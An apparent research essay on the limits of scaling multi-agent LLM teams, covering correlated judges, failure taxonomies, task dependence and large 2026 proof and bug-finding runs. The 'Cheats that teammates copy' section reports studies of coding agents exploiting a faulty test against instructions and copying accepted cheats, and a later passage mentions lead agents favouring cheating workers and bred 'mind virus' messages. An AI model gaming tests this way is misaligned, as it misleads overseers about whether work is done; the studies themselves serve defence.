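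Voting by many copies has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

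*SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family. At that value, a thousand judges would count as about 1.9 independent votes, and identical copies might count as even fewer. These judges could only read and give an opinion, but a research agent can also run a test, and the result of a well-designed test doesn't depend on the agent's weights.

### Why early teams failed

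*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Problems of system design, such as repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, made up 32.3%, and poor verification made up 23.5%. Checking probably matters more than the last figure suggests, since a mistake of any type spoils the final result only if no check stops it. Adding a verification step improved task success by 15.6% in one test.

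The systems in the 2025 study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its failure shares are a poor guide to current teams, partly because people now build harnesses differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that lost histories and repeated steps, as the 2025 study defined them, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures reported on GitHub, and 63% were of types with no counterpart among the 2025 study's 14.

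Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not be enough, and verification still seems to be a weak point. When *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) classified failed attempts to fix real software bugs using the 14 failure types, verification failures were common. Agents also often ignored advice from another model.

### Whether an error grows or dies out

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim like that of an infection. In each round, an agent without the claim has probability β of adopting it from each agent it reads that holds it, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. If every agent reads d others, the claim spreads at first when βd is greater than δ.

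For decentralised teams, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, and the false claim ended up in 98% of the agents' outputs. At these values, the claim spreads even if each agent reads only one colleague. If each agent read five, δ would have to exceed 1.85 to stop it, which is impossible for a probability. The team would instead have to make agents slower to adopt claims or have them read fewer colleagues. But Zheng and colleagues' agents needed five or six contacts each for wrong hypotheses to die out, because refutations spread through the same contacts. Xie and colleagues planted their false claims, and δ would presumably be higher in a team that could test such claims.

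Errors can also shrink as work passes between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of three agents answered factual questions, and each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. A score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 along the chain, but factual accuracy fell slightly too, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents therefore seem to have removed doubtful claims without making the answers more correct.

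### One lying scout among four

Anthropic tested whether an agent notices that a colleague is unreliable by having Claude models make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the other scouts' reports. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

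Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Mythos 5 also did best in the hidden-profile test, so a more capable model can apparently be better both at spotting false reports and at believing a lone agent that is right.

An agent could catch the lying scout only because two other scouts had seen some of the same things. A team that removes all duplicated effort loses this protection. An honest mistake may be harder to catch than habitual lying, because an agent that is wrong only once leaves no pattern of contradictions.

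### Cheats that teammates copy

Agents may also copy work that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

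In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents working alone, with no example to copy, also cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions mentioned that passing code would be accepted.

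Cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before acceptance. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

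Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the result depends heavily on the task.

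Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats frequently, Opus 5 much less and GPT-5.5 almost never. Developers can therefore probably train models to resist copying cheats, although a model that resists one kind may still copy another. In some of Hu and colleagues' chains, cheating continued after the agent that introduced it was gone. Code review reduced cheating, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

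A brief warning in the instructions may protect agents against some other kinds of contagion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred messages that persuaded agents to take up a cause and pass it on, and found that such a warning made agents almost immune. It may work less well against cheats, because a cheat appears to complete the agents' task, whereas a cause distracts them from it.

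Replacing an agent can also reduce cheating learned from earlier examples, although discarding its context loses findings. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

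### A false result near the start of a research programme

An early false result has many chances to spread through a research programme. Suppose each new result builds on one earlier result, chosen at random, and the tenth result is false but nobody discovers the mistake. On average, 10% of all the results will eventually depend on it. If each new result builds on two earlier ones, roughly 40% of the first 100 results and 80% of the first 1,000 will depend on it. Some of those results may still be correct, but someone would have to check each of them.

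Errors that make results look better are more likely to spread because agents prefer the best results. Suppose 1% of experiments on the training script contain a measurement error that shows a false saving of ten minutes, while the best real improvements save two. With ten experiments, the top result has about a 10% chance of being false. With a thousand, about ten results will be false, and they will probably all rank above the real improvements. A lead agent that assigns more agents to the most promising direction would then assign them to work based on errors. Hu and colleagues similarly observed that lead agents sometimes favoured workers that cheated.

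The time lost also grows with the size of the team. If a false result misleads everyone for a day, a team of ten loses 240 agent-hours and a team of a thousand loses 24,000. A false negative can be even harder to correct, because agents that believe it have no reason to run the experiments that would contradict it.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Experimental research has no proof checker to filter results, but the team can repeat a result on fresh data before others build on it. Repeating only the results that others will build on uses little computing power, but a one-hour experiment then takes two hours in total to produce a confirmed result, and adding agents does not shorten the wait.

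## Dependence between steps, and which tasks can be divided

A team that repeats only its best results must wait for the first results to know which ones to repeat. This is an example of task dependence, where one step cannot start until another has finished. A task's serial depth, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, limits how much any team can speed it up, even a team whose agents never duplicate work or misunderstand each other.

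### Total work and the longest chain

Suppose the agents with the training script follow this plan, in which every run takes an hour.

| Step | Runs | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which parts of the script are slow | 1 | nothing |
| Test eight changes to those parts, one per run | 8 | the first run |
| Combine the changes that helped | 1 | all eight tests |
| Try three learning rates on the combined version | 3 | the combined run |
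| Repeat the best result | 1 | all three learning rates |

One agent needs 14 hours for the 14 runs. The longest chain contains one run from each step, so no team can finish in less than five hours, and the speed-up cannot exceed 14/5, or 2.8. Four agents finish in six hours and eight agents in five, and a ninth or tenth agent would have nothing to do.

A dependency graph shows each run as a point, with arrows to the runs that wait for it. If the graph contains W hours of work and its longest path takes D hours, N agents need at least W/N hours and at least D hours, so their speed-up is at most the smaller of N and W/D. If they have no coordination overhead and never sit idle while a run is ready to start, they need at most D + (W−D)/N hours, which is what Amdahl's law gives for a serial share of D/W. Under those conditions, four agents on this plan are guaranteed a speed-up of at least 1.9.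 They reach 2.3, and the upper limit is 2.8.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that steps off the longest path through the graph don't affect the finishing time, but every step adds to the cost. Extra agents can also make a team look faster than it is. If ten agents make the same eight searches, they complete 80 searches in the time of eight, which looks like a tenfold speed-up, although one agent would have finished just as soon. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) therefore considers speed-up together with answer quality, total tokens and the length of the longest chain. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot used a measure similar to chain length, a count of critical steps, to distinguish real parallel progress from padding when it trained Kimi K2.5 to direct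 up to 100 subagents.

### The Google and MIT experiment

The largest controlled comparison of divisible and sequential tasks comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. They used five architectures:

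- A single agent did everything.
- In an independent team, three agents worked without communicating, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent directed three workers for up to five rounds and checked and combined their results.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated with one another for three rounds.
- A hybrid team had a lead agent, and its workers could also message each other.

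The table shows average success rates, with each team's change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | independent (−11%) |
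| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | independent (−14.9%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | centralised (−19.2%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The financial questions divide well. One agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead combines their findings. The Minecraft task is to craft an item from a set of materials. As The Decoder explains, each crafting action changes the inventory that later actions depend on. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

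The extra agents could not help with planning because its steps depend on each other. They did harm because the architectures divided the task anyway, instead of leaving two agents idle while the third did the work. A lead agent that recognised the task as sequential and gave it to one agent would have avoided most of the loss.

### Turns, tokens and repeated work

Kim and colleagues define overhead as the percentage by which a team's turns exceed a single agent's. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams took 27.7, an overhead of 285%. Overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. This definition counts every additional turn as overhead, even those in which agents did useful work.

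The researchers report giving all architectures the same token budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. That would leave a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a centralised team about 170. This smaller budget per turn could explain why teams reasoned poorly on tasks that required close attention to a changing state.

But some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile with equal token use. Single agents and centralised teams had similar overall success rates (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal tokens their success per token should also have been similar, but the study reports that it was about three times as high for single agents. If the teams did use more tokens, their reported losses on planning understate their disadvantage, and part of their gain on finance may have come from the extra tokens.

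Redundancy, the average similarity between the agents' outputs, ranged from 0.41 in centralised teams to 0.50 in decentralised ones. It measures duplicated effort imperfectly, because agents that reach the same correct answer by different routes also produce similar outputs.

### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most widely repeated figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. In their summary for Google, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

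One of the full study's two measures, task-level error amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio was 1.9 on the Minecraft task and 0.57 for centralised teams on the financial questions, where those teams failed less often than a single agent.

The 17.2 estimates, from the tokens in the run records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The same measure is 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. This order is plausible, since a lead that checks its workers' answers can stop some mistakes before they reach the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit that shows why the 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If agents make errors independently and any one error spoils the result,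 a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, so for three agents the ratio is at most three.

Trace-level error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other coordination measures. They could hardly have detected one, because they used a single error amplification value per architecture for all six benchmarks. With only five values, a statistical model cannot separate the effect of error amplification from that of the other differences between the architectures.

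### The 45% threshold and the predictive model

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the benefit of a larger team is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236z, where z is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero at z = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software bugs and command-line tasks.

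Part of this effect is arithmetic. Single agents succeeded on 63% of office tasks, so a team could improve on that rate by at most 59% in relative terms and could not have repeated the 80.8% gain seen on other tasks. The averages also fit the threshold only loosely. Decentralised teams improved on office tasks, where single agents were well above the threshold, and the best teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents were well below it. Planning tasks are sequential, and single agents were also above the threshold on them, so either factor could explain the losses there.

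The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of combinations suggests, because the combinations come from only six benchmarks. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value for the effect behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105 and was no longer significant. The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor by itself, but this only shows that teams tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. In VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*, one of the researchers argues that naturally divisible tasks will keep benefiting from teams however capable the models become.

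The full predictive model has 20 parameters and explains 37.3% of the variation in performance among held-out combinations. A simpler model that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add very little. An earlier version with four benchmarks explained 51.3%, so adding two more benchmarks made performance much harder to predict.

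The model is better at ranking architectures, and correctly identified the best one for 87% of held-out combinations. But when the researchers tested it on web research with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models, it ranked the hybrid first each time, although a centralised or decentralised team always did better. The best teams succeeded on 48% to 50% of these tasks, compared with 34% to 45% for single agents, so newer models could still benefit from teamwork.

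The study provides little evidence about large teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of turns grew roughly as team size to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team multiplied its turns by about 3.3. With a fixed token budget, this leaves each agent less room to reason as the team grows, though a developer with spare chips could raise the budget.

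### Coding projects with known dependencies

Kim and colleagues measured success rates, so their results do not show whether teams finished sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured time in their coding projects and chose which subtasks depended on others. In the mixed projects, where half of the work was divisible, ten subtasks formed a chain and ten were independent.

On these projects, the dependency graph allows five agents a slightly larger speed-up than the 1.7 given by Amdahl's law. If all subtasks take equally long, two agents are enough for a speed-up of 2, because one can work through the chain of ten while the other does the ten independent subtasks. Amdahl's law gives a lower figure because it assumes that all other agents wait during the serial part. Teams on the mixed projects therefore fell further short of the possible speed-up than a comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

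Besides losing speed, teams that organised themselves did less reliable work. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned subtasks in advance. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were complete. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were not significantly faster.

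Self-organisation did reduce the delay caused by slow agents. With fixed assignments, the slowest agent in each round took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could take over unfinished subtasks. The delay under fixed assignments was longer on projects with more dependencies, since one slow agent holds up every subtask that depends on its work. A lead could combine the two approaches by enforcing the order of the subtasks and giving each one that is ready to the next free agent. In research, nobody can fully specify the dependencies in advance, so the lead would first have to discover them.

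### Which parts of machine learning research divide

A parameter sweep, which trains the same model with many different settings, is among the easiest kinds of research to divide. A hundred one-hour runs with settings chosen in advance add up to 100 hours of work but have a serial depth of one hour, so with enough chips, a hundred agents could finish them in an hour.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides experiments almost perfectly among workers on a small scale. When training is slow, an agent that runs one experiment at a time can test only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. The AIRA2 system gives each of eight workers its own GPU, the type of chip used for training, and a new experiment as soon as it finishes the last one. It completes about eight times as many experiments as a system with one GPU.

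Running eight times as many experiments does not necessarily produce eight times the progress, because each experiment can build only on results available when it started. The system allows a single code run to take up to nine hours. If every improvement required a nine-hour run and built on the previous one, the system could complete only two improvements a day, however many GPUs it had.

Extra agents can add little when each experiment depends on the last result, as a simple search shows. Suppose there are 1,023 possible learning rates, training fails above some unknown value, and a team wants the highest rate that works. One agent tests the middle rate, discards half of the range and repeats, which takes ten runs. Three agents can test three evenly spaced rates at once and discard three quarters of the range, so they need five rounds. Thirty-one agents need two rounds, and 1,023 agents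 need one.

The speed-up in this search with N agents is log₂(N+1), or 2 for three agents, 5 for 31 and 10 for 1,023. The average λ falls from 0.63 with three agents to 0.33 with 1,023, even though the agents coordinate perfectly and never wait for a chip. The largest team finishes in one round by running every experiment that the lone agent might have chosen at any of its ten steps. Covering each additional step in the same round roughly doubles the number of agents required.

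Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, describe a similar trade-off in neural networks, where using fewer layers can require exponentially more units in each. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many blanks independently, with hard ones, in which each blank depends on others. They call a problem inherently serial if no network of manageable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the problem. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would apply only to the hardest cases, and particular research problems might have shortcuts or good approximate answers.

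A laboratory usually has many research questions, so its work as a whole is easier to divide than the search for one learning rate. A thousand agents could run a hundred such searches at once, with ten agents on each. This helps if progress depends on answering many separate questions, but much less if most of them cannot be asked until one difficult question is answered.

The updates in a long training run must also happen in order, because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Many chips can share the calculations within an update, but additional research agents cannot perform later updates in advance. Engineers can sometimes relax this ordering. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was about twice as fast when the model's task attempts and the updates ran at the same time on separate GPUs, although the model then learned from attempts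 by a version up to one update old. In a separate test, adding workers to run the attempts raised throughput 2.8 times, after which the GPU was fully occupied and more workers did not help.

### Better coordination, faster chips or cheaper experiments

Better coordination can remove waiting that the task does not require. Agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) could launch several training runs at once, but they spent their time debugging coordination failures and got worse results than agents that ran experiments one after another. In one case, an agent launched three runs, received only empty logs and scored zero. Better tools or more capable agents could prevent such failures. Dividing the problem better can also remove dependence, as in Carlini's test, where agents could work on different files of the Linux kernel.

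Even with perfect coordination, the 14-run plan contains a five-hour chain of dependent steps. The team could save an hour by trying the three learning rates without first checking that the combined version trains properly, but this would waste three runs if the combination failed. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar use of spare computing power, in which agents pursue several possible next steps and later discard those that prove unnecessary. As the search for a learning rate shows, the computing power this strategy requires rises quickly with each step the team looks ahead.

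Faster chips shorten the chain directly. If every run took half as long, the plan would take two and a half hours. Adding more chips of the same speed would help only if a single run could use several of them efficiently, which is why Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue for faster processors as well as more parallel ones. Faster-thinking agents would help much less. If an agent thinks for ten minutes before each one-hour run, thinking ten times as fast would cut each step from 70 minutes to 61. Until runs become faster or cheaper, a project like this has a ceiling similar to the one Trammell proposes for research effort.

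Smaller experiments can shorten the time the chain takes without faster chips. If the team used a smaller model with ten-minute runs for the first four steps, and the full-size model only for the last, the plan would take 100 minutes instead of 300. But a change that speeds up training of the small model may not help the large one, and the team would then have to repeat part of the chain at full size.

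## Runs with hundreds to ten thousand agents

In most of the controlled experiments, teams of a few agents did worse than a single agent or only slightly better. In the second half of 2026, however, AI companies reported successes with much larger teams on much harder problems. These runs show that a thousand agents can finish a project together. They were not designed to measure a speed-up, so they are far weaker evidence of how much of the agents' effort was wasted.

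### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of the proof, which means they rewrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A written proof skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of earlier work, but a Lean proof must spell all of this out. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

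Several earlier attempts failed, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

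The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that stores a project as a dependency graph. Each point is an exact statement that needs a proof, with links to the smaller statements it follows from. An agent that finds a statement too hard can split it, and any other agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. No agent has to remember the whole project. Every statement and every proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *Prove2Me* that they designed the platform so that agents could build on one another's work and reuse existing results.

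Exact statements can also shorten the wait between dependent steps. Suppose theorem B follows from theorem A. Once the team has settled the wording of A, one agent can prove that A implies B while another is still proving A, so a long chain of theorems need not take long to prove. But if A is false, the work on B was probably useless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether one another's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, and that this caught several false ones early.

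The team had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, so it evidently did not run out of pieces to work on. But the agents did not predict their own progress well. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps, and they finished it that evening. A lead that assigned agents according to such estimates would often assign too many or too few to a task. With a graph, an agent that finishes early can take another open statement.

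### A thousand agents and a shared database

In November 2026, Martin described a second run, with 1,000 agents and neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. Each agent had a sandbox on its own virtual machine. A single shared machine had reached its limit at about 100 agents, when more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

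The agents shared their proofs through a Git repository and used a Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database can handle simultaneous changes from a thousand agents, so it can enforce claims much as the version-control software did for Carlini's sixteen agents. An agent can query the database for only the entries it needs, such as the unclaimed tasks in one part of the proof, instead of reading reports from the other 999 agents.

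One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The team started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), or about one for every 17 agents, so most helpers would have had little to do unless the team divided the statements further. The agents received no advice on how to organise the work beyond the two roles.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Unlike Cursor's overloaded lead agents, its single lead did not stall the project, perhaps because the helpers could find tasks and information in the database without waiting for the lead.

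### Why the two times give no value of λ

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second run was 9.2 times as fast as the first. Anthropic gives the size of the first team only as "dozens". If it had 50 agents, and the increase to 1,000 had been the only change, λ over that range would be log 9.2 / log 20, or 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.60 for a first team of 24 agents and 0.95 for one of 96.

An exact count would not solve the problem, because almost everything else changed too.

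| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | internal, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | one lead, Git and a database |
| Starting material | the goal in one line, and files from two earlier projects | 60 statements, definitions, a one-sentence outline and 47 proved lemmas |
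| Human direction | occasional advice on priorities | none during the run |

The 47 lemmas are smaller theorems that the first team proved on the way to the main one. The lemmas and the outline gave the second team a head start, and the newer model probably helped too. Working without Prove2Me and the researcher's advice may have slowed the second team down.

Total token use fell by two thirds, though a parallelism penalty should have raised it. This also suggests that the second team had less work to do or did it much more efficiently.

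The thousand agents also wrote slowly, at about 19 tokens per second each (two billion tokens in 28.7 hours), while even a first team of 96 would have averaged 66 each. The helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean, the safety check on every command, or something to do. The model itself may also have run more slowly.

A proper test of the coordination penalty would repeat the second run with the same model, tools and lemmas, but with teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The headline results of the two runs include no such comparison. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a lone agent would need about 230 days to write two billion tokens, though it might need far fewer tokens because it would have nobody to coordinate with. If it needed a tenth as many tokens, it would finish in 23 days, making the team's speed-up 19 and its average λ 0.43. If it needed half as many, the speed-up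 would be 97 and λ would be 0.66. The thousand agents were therefore almost certainly much faster than one, but measuring the penalty would require a single-agent run lasting weeks or months.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Unlike the Fermat teams, they had no human proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop infinite speeds in finite time.

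OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of different sizes in which agents could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group for the next round of prompts. The groups could therefore develop separate ideas before seeing one another's, which should have reduced the imitation that a shared memory can cause. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once.

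An important part of the work also had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents launched, so the enlarged effort lasted at most about 38 hours. Starting with 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes might not have saved much time, because they would not have had the Euler solution to build on.

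The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Averaged over 10,000 agents, that is 270 messages per agent, or one message for every 48,000 output tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 100 million ordered pairs of sender and receiver. If each message went to one agent, then in at least 97% of those pairs the sender never messaged the receiver. The team apparently limited coordination overhead by leaving most agents uninformed about most of the others. If many messages went to a whole group, however, agents may have read far more messages than they sent.

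OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of that.

A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would take 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, so an equal-token comparison is impractical here. OpenAI could have compared 10,000 agents with 1,000, but it reports no such test, and it switched to a further trained model during the run. It also doesn't explain how the agents in the successful group divided their work. They may have built the proof together, or most may have explored ideas that led nowhere until a few found one that worked. In the second case,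 the group would resemble a very large set of independent attempts, and its speed-up would depend mainly on luck and on how varied the attempts were.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group is roughly a finite collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have found all the simple ones fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, formalised the whole proof in 24 days.

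The staff also contributed considerably. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start, divides the proof into about 100 milestones and lists 31 human contributors. Translating the articles into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project had to take a different route. A long dependency graph therefore needs to allow for changes even when the proof is decades old.

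The finished project has 43.1 million lines of Lean, or 1.8 million a day, compared with 1.2 million a day for the first Fermat team. The higher rate does not mean that Axiom's agents were faster, because a high line count may partly reflect duplicated or roundabout proofs. The second Fermat team proved the same theorem as the first with a seventh of the lines.

Axiom's headline figures do not include tokens, the exact number of agents, a single-agent run or the hours its staff worked. Staff hours matter because directing agents is also coordination. If people spent thousands of hours dividing the proof and deciding how to handle its errors, measuring only the agents' time would leave out much of the overhead.

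### Seventy planted bugs

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets a lead agent direct up to 1,000 subagents at once. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run, while the team of agents consistently found 66.

The length of the code probably explains much of the difference. At around ten tokens a line, the code is more than a million tokens long. That is a lot for one agent to examine closely, but a subagent can read one small piece carefully.

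But repeated runs by a single agent would also find more bugs. If each run found a random 27 of the 70, six runs together would find about 66 on average. If each found only 14, it would take thirteen runs to find that many. Some bugs are harder to find than others, so more runs would be needed in practice, but a team of hundreds could easily use more tokens than all those runs combined. 杨 gives the feature's limit of 1,000 agents but not how many took part, how many tokens they used or how many false alarms they raised. The demonstration therefore shows that organised subagents searched more thoroughly, but not that they do better than separate runs using the same number of tokens.

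### What made the large projects workable

Agents can work separately on pieces of the formal proofs and the bug search. The pieces of a proof depend on one another, but an agent can use another agent's theorem by reading only its exact statement, not the proof. This removes most of the communication that small teams had trouble with, such as explaining what values their code needed.

Software can come close to this if someone settles the shared decisions first. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One group of agents first worked out how long each piece of stored data had to remain available, which Rust requires programmers to specify. Agents then translated the files in parallel, with two reviewers for each. The translation came to about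 750,000 lines and took eleven days from the first commit to the merge. A new program is harder to divide because, as Anthropic observes in its August study, large software projects develop dependencies that keep changing as they grow.

Easy, automated checking was just as important. Lean verifies each proof, so agents don't have to trust its author, and an accepted theorem stays true whatever the rest of the team does. Sumner's agents had Bun's existing tests, and the translation passed 99.8% of them. In both cases, checking was likely to expose an error before hundreds of other agents had built on it.

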